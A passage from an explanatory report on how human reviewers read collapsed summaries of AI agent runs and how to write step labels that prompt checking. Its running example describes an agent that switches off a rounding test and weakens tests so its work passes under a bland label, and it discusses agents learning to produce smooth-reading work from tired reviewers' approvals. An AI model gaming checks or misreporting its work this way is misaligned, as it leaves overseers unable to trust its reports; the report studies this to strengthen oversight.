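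The median participant scrolled through only 30% of the overview. Few went on to the sources. On phones, 19% of people clicked a citation, and on desktops, 7.4% clicked anything inside the overview. A log of "show more" clicks would therefore greatly overstate how carefully people read. A log of opened steps would likewise overstate how carefully a reviewer read if they opened step 8, read the first two edits and closed it.

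Growth Memo claims that people look more closely when more is at stake, and its figures partly support this. Average scroll depth was 52% for health searches and 34% for discount codes. But how-to searches, such as how to waterproof fabric boots, reached 54%. That may be because people following instructions need to read to the end.

### People who were asked to check

None of these people had the job of finding mistakes. Participants in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) had a task closer to that. The researchers asked 12 undergraduates to question nine chatbots, study the answers and judge their accuracy. They told the students nothing about references, but recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked one.

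The hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at roughly 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots whose references were often poor. Ouyang and Narechania conclude that the students judged answers by whether they sounded plausible.

The paper doesn't define what the 12% is out of. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so clicking 12% of the references would mean about one check per answer, which isn't bad. If the students instead clicked a reference in 12% of the answers, they checked only one answer in eight. The study had only 12 students, who lost nothing if they judged wrongly, so it can't establish a rate for reviewers. It does suggest that asking people to judge accuracy isn't enough to make them look at the evidence.

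### Older studies of clicking

Researchers studied these habits long before AI summaries. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes as they used Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To test whether this was because the first result was usually better, the researchers swapped the top two for some students without telling them. The students still favoured whichever result came first, even when the description of the second was a better match, because they trusted the search engine to put the best result on top.

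Attention on search pages has moved little since 2005, even though the pages have changed a great deal. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people in late 2025 on pages with an AI answer above the ordinary results. The top left of the page still attracted the most attention.

A reviewer has less reason to trust position than someone searching the web. Search engines are designed to put the best result first, whereas a run summary normally lists steps in the order the agent took them, regardless of importance. A reviewer who reads a run summary like a page of search results will give the early steps too much attention.

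Piccardi, Redi and colleagues recorded every click on a reference in English Wikipedia for a month (*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, 2020). Readers clicked a reference in about 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on phones. Readers clicked references more often in short articles and lower-quality ones, which suggests that they turned to the references when the article didn't have what they wanted.

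Sharing a link is more like approving a run than skipping Wikipedia's references is, because it passes the material on to other people. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) studied more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the time, people shared the link without clicking on it first, though some may have read the article elsewhere. They were more likely to share political links unread when the content matched their own views, so they seem to have looked least carefully when they expected to agree. Reviewers who expect a clean run could easily accept reassuring labels without opening the steps.

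The table lists the main rates with what each one is out of.

| What people could open | Rate | Out of | Date of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References in a Wikipedia article | 0.29% | Page views | One month; published 2020 | Piccardi and colleagues |
| Sources cited in a Google AI Overview | About 1% | Visits to pages with an overview | March 2025 | Chapekis and colleagues |
| Papers cited in an Asta report | About 5% | Reports | February–August 2025 | Haddad and colleagues |
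| References in a ChatGPT answer | About 12% | Not defined | 2025 | Ouyang and Narechania |
| Articles cited in a newspaper's AI answer | 14.3% | Searches by readers given AI answers | October–November 2024 | Lee and colleagues |
| A news link, before sharing it | About 25% | Shares | 2017–2020 | Sundar and colleagues |
| The rest of a shortened AI Overview | 88% | Participants | 2025 | Growth Memo |

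In most rows of the table, the hidden material was evidence for something people had already read, and they opened it less than 15% of the time. In the last row, it was more of what they wanted. A collapsed step is usually evidence, because the reviewer already has the finished work and the agent's account of it. Designers without their own data should therefore plan for rates closer to those at the top of the table than at the bottom.

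### Three reasons for a low rate

Suppose reviewers open step 8 in 6% of runs. In the other runs, they may already have what they need, they may find opening the step too much trouble, or the label may give them no reason to look. In the break-even rule, the first means the step would add little value, the second means a high c, and the third means a low estimate of p. Each calls for a different remedy, but reviewers' reasons can't be determined from a log that shows only that nobody clicked. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about news readers, who may not click because they are satisfied or because they have lost interest.

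There is good evidence that people often stop because they have what they need. Wikipedia readers clicked references less when the article was better. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with overviews clicked less and were just as satisfied. But satisfaction is weak evidence when someone is checking for errors, because a person who has missed a mistake feels as satisfied as one who had nothing to miss. To find out whether reviewers have what they need, a designer has to test what they know, for example by asking those who approve a run without opening step 8 whether all the original tests still ran. If most of them answer correctly, the top level contains enough information.

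The effect of effort is easier to test, because a designer can reduce the effort of opening something and leave everything else alone. The students who checked chatbot answers hovered over references more often than they clicked them, perhaps because hovering is quicker and doesn't take the reader to another page. Comparing devices is less reliable, because the layouts and the users differed as well as the screen size. Wikipedia readers clicked references about four times as often on desktop computers as on phones, but in the Growth Memo study, people on phones used citations more.

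To test a label, a designer should change its wording while keeping the hidden contents and the effort needed to open them the same. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment for AI answers, varying the text and the placement of citations separately. A designer can also use Joachims and colleagues' swap to test the effect of position. If openings jump when the same label moves from eighth place to second, reviewers are going by position and paying little attention to the labels' wording.

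The following results are invented, but they show how the tests work together. A team starts with an opening rate of 6% for step 8 and gives three changes to separate groups of reviewers:

- Making the step open instantly, without a page load, raises the rate to 8%.
- Asking reviewers whether all the original tests ran, after they approve the run, finds that 85% wrongly answer yes.
- Changing the label to "Switched off the rounding test" raises the rate to 45%.

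The reviewers clearly lacked information they needed. The main problem was the step's label, and the effort of opening the step had little to do with it. If 85% of reviewers had said they already knew about the disabled test, the team could reasonably have left the step closed. Real results will usually be less clear, since a reviewer can find a step both tedious to open and uninteresting.

### From casual readers to paid reviewers

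Most of the people in these studies were looking things up for themselves. They could stop as soon as they had an answer they liked, and many of their questions hardly mattered. A reviewer is responsible for the result and is paid for the time spent checking it. Reviewers ought therefore to open hidden material more often, and studies of people reviewing agents' work are better evidence of how much more often they do.

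Other differences could lower the rate. Asta's typical user made two queries, whereas a reviewer might see twenty summaries a day and stop noticing the labels. People who work with agents are also likely to be comfortable with AI, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, having a summary available reduced clicking most among such people. A missed defect often harms the company or its customers rather than the reviewer, while a wrong answer to a search usually harms the searcher.

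The percentages therefore don't carry over to paid reviewers of agent runs, but some of the patterns probably do. People click less when the top of the page appears to answer their question. They favour items near the top, and individuals differ greatly. These patterns appeared in different groups using quite different tools, and there is no obvious reason why paying people would remove them.

Designers can use this evidence to decide how much to rely on reviewers opening a step. Adding more reviewers helps less than they might expect. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 10% chance of opening step 8, there is a 73% chance that none of them will open it. The real figure would probably be higher, because all three would be reading the same two-word label.

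## Why reviewers stop when a summary looks fine

Three reviewers could all wrongly approve the invoice run without opening step 8, and none of them would have to be careless. They could all be following the same rule, one that works on most runs.

### The stopping rule

The rule is a form of satisficing, and it goes like this:

1. The reviewer sets a standard, usually without putting it into words. For the invoice run it might be "the labels cover what I asked for, and the tests pass".
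2. The reviewer reads down the labels looking for a sign of trouble, such as a failed test or a change to a file that has nothing to do with tax.
3. No such sign turns up.
4. The reviewer approves the run.

On the invoice run, this takes about one of the ten minutes available. The rule works well for visible failures. If the agent had left the rounding test on, step 9 would have shown a failed test, and almost any reviewer would have opened that step.

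A silent defect gets through because the rule depends on visible signs of trouble, and a silent defect has none. Suppose that out of 100 runs, five fail visibly, three contain a silent defect and 92 are sound. A quick scan of the labels catches the five visible failures. Three of the remaining 95 runs contain a silent defect, which is 3.2%, slightly more than the 3% before the scan. The reviewer has good reason to worry less about visible failures in those 95 runs, but not about silent defects.

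People also lower their standards as they go. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were rushed or when little was at stake. One examined the AI's work closely at first, then decided it was doing a good job and left it to work on its own. Another started checking again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

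### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people, most of whom rated their Python programming as intermediate. Each person did six short tasks, and in each task a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They couldn't hand in the code until it passed automatic checks. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

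The tasks came in three conditions:

- **No defect:** the code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect:** the code was wrong but passed the checks.
- **Visible failure:** the code was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Everyone met each condition once in each of two rounds, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

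Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The second rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday review, because participants had just seen their results. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly.

Participants missed the silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

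They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. But they also spent 62% of their time not typing on the tasks they got right, compared with 43% on the others, which fits with stopping to read and think.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager deciding which approvals to recheck would learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked less than usual than by asking how sure they are.

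Few of the misses happened because participants made no extra checks. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, they made at least one check beyond the required ones. But in 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, participants tested for a plausible problem other than the actual defect. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

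A check can need to be quite specific to catch an error. In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Reviewers can miss problems in the same way when they check a collapsed summary. In the invoice run, a reviewer who opens step 9 will find a clean test log, and this will add to the count of opened steps, but the disabled test is in step 8. A reviewer who opens the right step may still miss the problem. The invoice example assumed that a reviewer who opens a bad step spots the problem 70% of the time, whereas these participants, with all the code on screen, fixed 39% of silent defects. With a 39% chance of spotting the problem, opening step 8 would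 be worth $3.90, barely more than the $3 it costs.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed the refund error in nine of 12 tasks, but only one in 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason.

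### What a visible failure does for the next task

When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed the defect in 1 of 11 (9%). This suggests that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success is enough to relax them again.

The evidence for that is weak. The 11 tasks came from just six people, and two more fixes would have raised the 9% to 27%. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the gap remained after the researchers allowed for each task's difficulty. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that came before a visible failure as on those after one.

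If the pattern holds up, an occasional failure would do little to keep reviewers of reliable agents alert. A reviewer who checks twenty runs a day and sees one obvious failure in the morning would be more alert for the next run and back to normal by the one after.

### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), a study of how people review agents' work in their own jobs. Most of the developers rarely looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, which makes watching them both more useful and more tedious.

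The developers used four shortcuts to review finished work. The most important was to treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. Many worked hard on the plan with the agent, then judged the finished work largely by whether the plan looked right. One said that "the only thing that matters is the end" and that they weren't interested in what the agent did in between.

An agent writes its plan before it runs into difficulties. In the invoice run, the plan in step 4 might have said that the agent would update the old tax amounts in the tests, which would have been sensible and true at the time. A reviewer who opened step 4 and approved of that plan would not have learned about the one action that mattered, which was that the agent later switched off the rounding test.

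The developers had good reason to know this. One who relied on plans also described agents that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one. Another said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent starts doing things nobody asked for.

The second shortcut was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Several developers added that this depends on the quality of the tests, and in the invoice run the agent had weakened the tests.

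Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's stated reasons or its closing summary for anything out of place. One asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large change, to see whether the main parts were there and connected. This works well for noticing a missing part but poorly for details such as a rounding error.

The developers trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two agents can make the same mistake, especially if the request was unclear.

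Not everyone took these shortcuts all the time. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. The researchers didn't inspect the code, so the interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the habits may be partly specific to that company.

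### When problems are rare

A reviewer who rarely finds a problem may become worse at catching one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found a similar effect in 2005, using pictures that loosely resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

Many researchers have since repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before saying a target was there, but their ability to tell targets from their surroundings didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report a larger increase in the evidence people wanted, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, so the true increase may be smaller.

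The shift was also larger in studies where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback is mostly confirmation that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of agent runs seldom get feedback so quickly, so the shift may be smaller for them than in the laboratory.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses happened because people saw the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They had 20 people look for tools among other objects, and let half of them press a key to take back their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools, and people with it missed 10%. A short delay in which a reviewer can withdraw an approval would catch this kind of error, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who never opened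 step 8.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explained misses in radiology, where people take 30 to 90 seconds over each X-ray. But rarity seems to matter there too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same breast cancer cases in two settings. In the clinic, where about 1% of cases were cancers, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary of the study. In a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways, but the specialists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where they thought the cases were real patients.

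*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar results for airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as hard to reduce. Boredom may be part of the cause. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) linked missed targets to wandering attention.

Wanting more evidence when problems are rare is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a label looks slightly odd, and odd labels are four times as common on bad steps as on sound ones. If half of all steps were bad, an odd label would mean an 80% chance of a problem. If 2% are bad, it means about a 7.5% chance. That is too low to justify rejecting the run, but it is far above the break-even probability of 0.86% for opening the step, so the reviewer should open it. Reviewers used to clean runs may wait for as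 much evidence before opening a step as they would need to reject the run.

### After the first find

Finding one problem can make people miss the next. Radiologists noticed this in the 1960s and called it satisfaction of search, on the theory that a doctor who finds one abnormality is satisfied and stops looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews half a century of research and reports only mixed support for that theory. In one study, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. Other researchers think the first find primes people to look for more of the same, or takes up attention and memory they need to find the second.

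The size of the effect is also in dispute. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual calculation is biased because it counts only the trials in which people found the obvious target first. This leaves out the trials in which the faint target was easy enough to find before the obvious one. When they corrected for this, the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets, and was smaller but still significant in another team's data.

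A newer experiment used the correction and still found the effect. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to find ghostly faces hidden in pictures of forests. Participants found a faint face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% when the picture also contained an obvious one. Among 18 radiologists, a smaller sample than the researchers wanted, the figures were 69% and 50%. The main group stopped sooner after finding the obvious face. When they missed the faint one, they had searched for 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when they had found nothing. Those who stopped soonest after a first find tended to show the largest effect.

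In the invoice run, suppose the reviewer opens step 7, finds a misspelled heading in the invoice template, and sends the run back without reaching step 8. The agent fixes the heading, and the second summary looks better. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues pointed out that every fix means reviewing the code again, since the agent may have changed other things. In the invoice run, a tired reviewer might look only at the heading.

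Finding one problem should make a reviewer more suspicious of the remaining steps. Participants in the coding experiment may have reacted this way when a visible failure made them wary on the next task. Reviewers might still miss a second problem in the same run because they have already decided that something is wrong, whereas on a new task they have to check again. No study here tested two defects in one agent run, so this explanation is a guess.

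Adamo and colleagues report that people miss fewer second targets when the first target disappears after they find it. A summary could similarly collapse a step after the reviewer has noted a problem there, though this may not work as well with text as with pictures.

### Whether stopping early is a fault

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce more than anyone can follow. They think much research on oversight calls for a level of attention that nobody can sustain. One developer said that watching and criticising every step doesn't scale for someone who has to move fast.

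Reading everything can also take longer than doing the task. Another developer, who wanted to make a change about as small as altering a font size, first spent quite a while working out the agent's code. Suppose a change would take two minutes by hand, and an agent makes it in three steps that each take 90 seconds to read. A reviewer who reads all three spends four and a half minutes to avoid two minutes of work. Evans and colleagues likewise say that being slow to report rare events is probably adaptive in most natural circumstances, though they think it may do harm in cancer screening.

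Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much less comfortable with the shortcuts. Passi also worked on the interviews. The three accept that shortcuts are practical and sometimes appropriate, but argue that people who oversee automated work for long periods lose the skills and alertness they need for it. A reviewer who at first chooses to take a shortcut can therefore end up unable to do anything else.

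They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to produce work that reads smoothly. Approving the invoice run would record a success for an agent that had switched off an inconvenient test.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often over many steps. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence for lost skills comes from self-reports and an early study of essay writing. It makes a good case that the loop could occur but does not show that it has.

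Both papers accept that nobody can read everything. But the coding experiment suggests that reviewers struggle to tell when a shortcut has stopped working, since participants felt nearly as sure when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The defence of shortcuts still holds for a reviewer who decides to check lightly because little is at stake, but it doesn't support stopping because the work feels right.

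Stopping early is therefore reasonable when a mistake would be cheap to undo, or when the thing the reviewer relied on would have looked different if the run had gone wrong. It's a lapse when neither is true. The four shortcuts can fall on either side:

| Shortcut | Reasonable | A lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the work by the plan | A separate check confirms that the agent kept to it | Nobody has compared the plan with what the agent did |
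| Trusting passing tests | The reviewer knows what the tests cover, and the agent can't change them | The agent edited the tests during the same run |
| Skimming | The likely mistakes are easy to see, such as a missing file | The likely mistakes are in details, such as rounding |
| Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject | The work is a prototype that nobody will rely on | Other people will rely on it, and no expert has looked |

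Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. A reviewer of the invoice run could write down, before reading any labels, that the worst mistake would be a wrong amount on a customer's bill. They would then have a reason to open the steps that changed the calculation and its tests. This fits the coding experiment, in which participants fixed most silent defects when they tested for a specific risk. Recording a view first takes effort, though, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

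By these standards, approving the invoice run after one minute is a lapse. Customers would receive the wrong bills, the agent had edited the tests before passing them, and the reviewer had nine minutes left. A reviewer who spent those minutes checking the calculation, the tests and the four other steps most likely to affect a bill would have done the job properly, even if the defect had been in "Removed temporary files".

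## Writing a one-line label that shows what lies beneath it

The reviewer of the invoice run has time to open only six of the twelve steps and must choose them by their labels alone. Search User Interfaces, a textbook on search design, says that people are unlikely to select even the most relevant search result if its title is uninformative or misleading. Reviewers are likewise unlikely to open a step labelled "Updated tests", even if it is the most relevant one.

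### Strong and weak scent

Some of the evidence on good labels comes from the hyperbolic tree, a display that fits a large hierarchy of labels on one screen by squeezing the outer branches. People were faster with it than with the Windows file browser when the labels pointed accurately to what they wanted, and slower when they didn't. In a second experiment, people using the hyperbolic tree looked at more labels, and at a faster rate, than people using a copy of the file browser. But they cut their search short where the labels were crowded and gave only weak scent.

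Another experiment tested a browser that shows more of the tree than the user clicked to open. People looked at more information than they did in an ordinary file browser but finished no sooner. In both browsers they were faster when the scent was strong. A designer who wants to fit more steps on the screen would probably do better to improve the labels first.

Blackmon, Polson and colleagues (2002) developed the Cognitive Walkthrough for the Web to find bad labels before users run into them. The designer describes a typical user's goal in 100 to 200 words. Software then estimates how close the goal is in meaning to each heading and link on the page, using latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that learns which words go together from large collections of text. Three experiments supported the method's predictions of how often users would succeed. Later experiments confirmed that people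 had serious difficulty with flagged labels that were left unrepaired.

The method covers faults such as a correct link in words the user doesn't know, a correct link with weak scent, and a wrong link that competes with the right one. "Updated tests" has weak scent, and a reviewer worried about the tests may well open the step directly below it, "Ran tests: all passed", instead. Changing the label to "Disabled test_round_half_even" would strengthen the scent for a programmer, but a reviewer from the accounts department might not recognise the name.

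People in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but a reviewer usually doesn't. A designer can still use the method by writing down what a reviewer would worry about, such as a customer being billed the wrong amount. If the label on the step most likely to cause that mistake is no closer to the worry than the other eleven labels, it needs rewriting.

### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code version 2.1.20 replaced file names with "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)". Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained why on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. When Claude Code first came out, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By early 2026, it often ran for minutes, hours or even days on Cherny's own work, and users were complaining that the output overwhelmed them. Claude Code also runs in a terminal, which has little space, a single font size and unreliable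 colours, and some terminals are very slow to draw text. Staff used the new display for more than a month before releasing it. Cherny said that most users preferred it, without giving figures, and admitted that it had "missed the mark" for some.

The critics mainly asked what anyone could do with the number of files. One asked whether it could ever show that the model was on the right track, and another said that Claude Code might as well show a spinning icon. A chief technology officer wanted the file names because, in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" can belong to quite different parts of the business, and the agent easily picks the wrong ones. This user wanted to see in the first three seconds that the agent was looking in the right place, and then move on to another task. Someone else used the names to decide when to interrupt the agent and give it more context.

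None of these people wanted to open anything. The names had let them check the agent's work at a glance. With only a count, they had to press a key or go without that information.

The choice was harder for a screen-reader user. The old display had given them a middle option, but they told Boris Cherny that the update had left them with "no information" or "all information". A screen reader speaks text aloud in order, so its user can't skim a long passage to find a file name.

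The company kept the count as the default but changed Claude Code's existing "verbose mode", which was for people who wanted more detail. The team cut this mode down to show file paths, and moved the model's reasoning and the output of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) behind Ctrl+O. Cherny told critics several times that verbose mode now did what they were asking for, but many still said they didn't want it because they remembered it as a flood of text. He eventually agreed that the team should probably have renamed it.

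Even Ctrl+O didn't show everything. One user found that it revealed only the last four messages, with the rest behind a second key, Ctrl+E. Cherny blamed slow terminals and promised to raise the number to between 10 and 20. After these changes, the display had three levels:

- The default view gave counts, such as "Read 3 files".
- Verbose mode gave the file paths.
- Ctrl+O gave the reasoning and the output of subagents and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points.

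Release notes from Anthropic (2026) show that Claude Code was hiding output before the dispute began. By April 2025, users had to press a key to see the full output of long tool results, and that September the shortcut for opening the transcript changed from Ctrl+R to Ctrl+O. Anthropic publishes new versions every few days, so the three levels may have changed since Cherny described them.

Cursor had a similar dispute in March 2026, when version 2.6.12 collapsed the shell commands its agent ran. In *Commands being executed are being hidden by default*, a user who approved each command by hand asked for a way to restore the old display, and later confirmed that a new setting had done so. In *Option to disable stdout folding in Cursor Agent CLI*, users of Cursor's command-line agent made a similar request for a setting that would show output in full.

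An agent that reads the wrong files will probably make the wrong edits, so a reviewer may need to know more than how many files it read. The count still has a reasonable defence, because reading a file changes nothing and a reviewer who is short of time should worry more about edits. One user in the Claude Code thread even wanted the program to hide all code and show only summaries, plans, decisions and questions.

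Showing a count instead of file names also saved less space than it seems to. "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)" is 31 characters long, and "Read tax.py, rates.py, invoice.py" is 33. Real file names are often longer, but the instruction takes up more than half of the first label, and showing it once at the bottom of the screen could make room for longer names.

### Six choices, in order

A designer can turn this into a procedure for whoever writes the labels, whether that is a person, a program or a language model:

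1. Name the action and its exact object.
2. State the result, not the intention.
3. State any departure from the instruction or the plan.
4. State what the agent didn't do or didn't find.
5. Show how much the step hides.
6. Cut the words that every label shares.

The first four decide what the label has to include, and the last two make it fit and easy to compare with its neighbours.

#### Name the action and its exact object

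A label names its object precisely enough if a reviewer could tell from it that the agent had picked the wrong object. "Read 3 files" fails this test because the label would be the same for any three files. "Read payment.py" may also fail in a company with several payment systems, where "Read payroll/payment.py" would pass. When there are too many objects to list, the label can name the most important ones and count the rest, as in "Edited tax.py, rates.py and 9 others".

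The names also have to mean something to the reviewer, as Blackmon and colleagues' unfamiliar links show. Developers who know the code can learn a lot from a file name. For anyone else, "the rounding code" is a better object than the file name.

#### State the result, not the intention

Claude Code's condensed display also included the line "Searched for 1 pattern". This doesn't show what the agent searched for or whether it found anything, and leaving out the result is arguably worse. "Old tax rate still used in 2 places" gives the outcome of the same search in about the same space. The invoice summary has a few labels with the same problem, including "Looked up the new rates" and "Prepared the change for release". Both would read the same if the agent had looked up the wrong rates or the preparation had failed halfway.

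Experimental evidence supports showing readers some of the contents. A search result usually has a snippet, a short extract from the page, under its title. In an eye-tracking study, *What are you looking for?*, Cutrell and Guan (2007) found that adding information to the snippet significantly improved people's performance when they were trying to find something out. A label that states a step's result works similarly, because it shows the reviewer part of the step's contents instead of describing the agent's effort.

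#### State any departure from the instruction or the plan

The interviews in the previous section showed that developers often judge an agent's work by its plan, so they need to know when the agent stops following it. The label should start with any departure from the plan, even if it was one action among many. For example, if step 8 contains five routine edits and one disabled test, the label should mention the disabled test first.

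Experiments haven't directly tested labels that mention departures from the plan, but the break-even rule gives a good reason to mention them. An agent usually departs from its plan because something didn't work, so a departure raises the chance that the step contains a problem. Mentioning it adds only a few words to the label, and none when the agent followed its plan.

#### State what the agent didn't do or didn't find

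An action that never happened has no label, so a reviewer who reads only the top level can't notice that it is missing. One Claude Code user often saw the model reason that it needed to look at three things and then not look at them. This user relied on the visible reasoning to catch such omissions and couldn't do so when the display hid it. Another watched for times when the agent lost a piece of information and began searching an entire directory tree for it, when the user could have supplied it in seconds.

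A one-line label has room to mention perhaps one thing the agent didn't do. That should be something the instruction or plan called for, or something a reader would otherwise assume had happened. "Updated the documentation" suggests that the agent updated all of it, so the label should say so if the agent skipped the French version. If a search failed, the label should name what was missing, as in "No rate found for books".

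#### Show how much the step hides

A number that says too little to serve as the whole label can still help when shown beside it. Willett, Heer and Agrawala (2007) tested such numbers, drawn as small bars, in *Scented Widgets*. They asked 28 students to explore charts of the US workforce from 1850 to 2000 and collect evidence for or against three claims, such as that technology was making occupations obsolete. For one claim, bars on the controls showed how many times earlier users had visited each chart. For another, the bars showed how many comments each chart had received, and for the third there were no bars. The researchers then counted relevant observations about charts that nobody had commented on before.

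Over the whole experiment, visit bars made no significant difference. But on the first task, when the data were new to them, students who saw the bars made 4.1 discoveries on average, compared with 1.9 for students who didn't. The advantage disappeared on the second and third tasks. The first-task figures are uncertain. They leave out one of the three claims, which had few relevant charts, so each average comes from only about six people.

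The students liked the bars much more consistently than they benefited from them. Of the 28, 24 ranked the version without bars as their least favourite, and few found the bars distracting. If the first-task result is real, marks should be most useful to reviewers who don't yet know the material, as most don't at the start of a run.

Willett and colleagues' bars showed what other people had done, not how much each chart contained, so they are only indirect evidence for showing the size of a step. The break-even rule depends on how long a step takes to read, so "about 90 seconds" would be more useful than "14 actions". Size is also a poor guide to risk. Sixty routine documentation edits would get a long bar and one disabled test a very short one, so a reviewer who followed the bars would read the edits instead of the disabled test.

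When several people review the same run, marks could show which steps someone has already opened, so that reviewers don't all choose the same ones. Willett and colleagues describe an earlier system that greyed out the parts of a chart people had already visited, to encourage them to look elsewhere. In a run summary, similar marks might lead reviewers to open steps they would otherwise skip, such as "Removed temporary files".

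Their design guidelines also apply to a list of steps:

- Use one scale for all the marks, and line them up so that people can compare them.
- Explain what the marks stand for.
- Keep the number of different marks small.
- Don't reuse a colour or icon that already means something else. If red means a failed test, a long step shouldn't be red.
- Be careful with marks that make one item stand out, because people will choose it more often whether or not they should.

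#### Cut the words that every label shares

Three of the twelve invoice labels begin with "Updated". Such shared words don help reviewers choose between labels. In the choice equation from Fu and Pirolli's simulation, if a shared word adds the same amount, k, to every score, the factor exp(k / τ) appears in every term and cancels out, so the chance of choosing each label stays the same.

Shared words can do harm, because in the simulation each word gets less attention as the link gets longer. In the earlier example, "Switched off the rounding test" scored 4 and the other eleven labels scored 1, so it had a 65% chance of being opened first. If shared words took up enough attention to shrink that gap from 3 to 1.5, the chance would fall to 29%.

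A label can usually omit the agent's name, the project's name, "successfully", and any instruction to press a key. It should omit a verb only if the verb adds nothing. "Updated" could mean almost anything, but "deleted" is worth keeping no matter how many steps begin with it.

### How long a label can be

The first four choices all add words, so a list of twelve labels takes longer to read. Research on search snippets gives a rough idea of how the added length affects readers, though the findings conflict.

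In Cutrell and Guan's study, extra text helped people find information but made them slower or less successful when they were looking for a particular website, perhaps because they had more to read before reaching the address. Reviewers can be doing either kind of search. Someone asking whether anything went wrong needs information, while someone looking for the step that changed tax.py needs to spot one name quickly.

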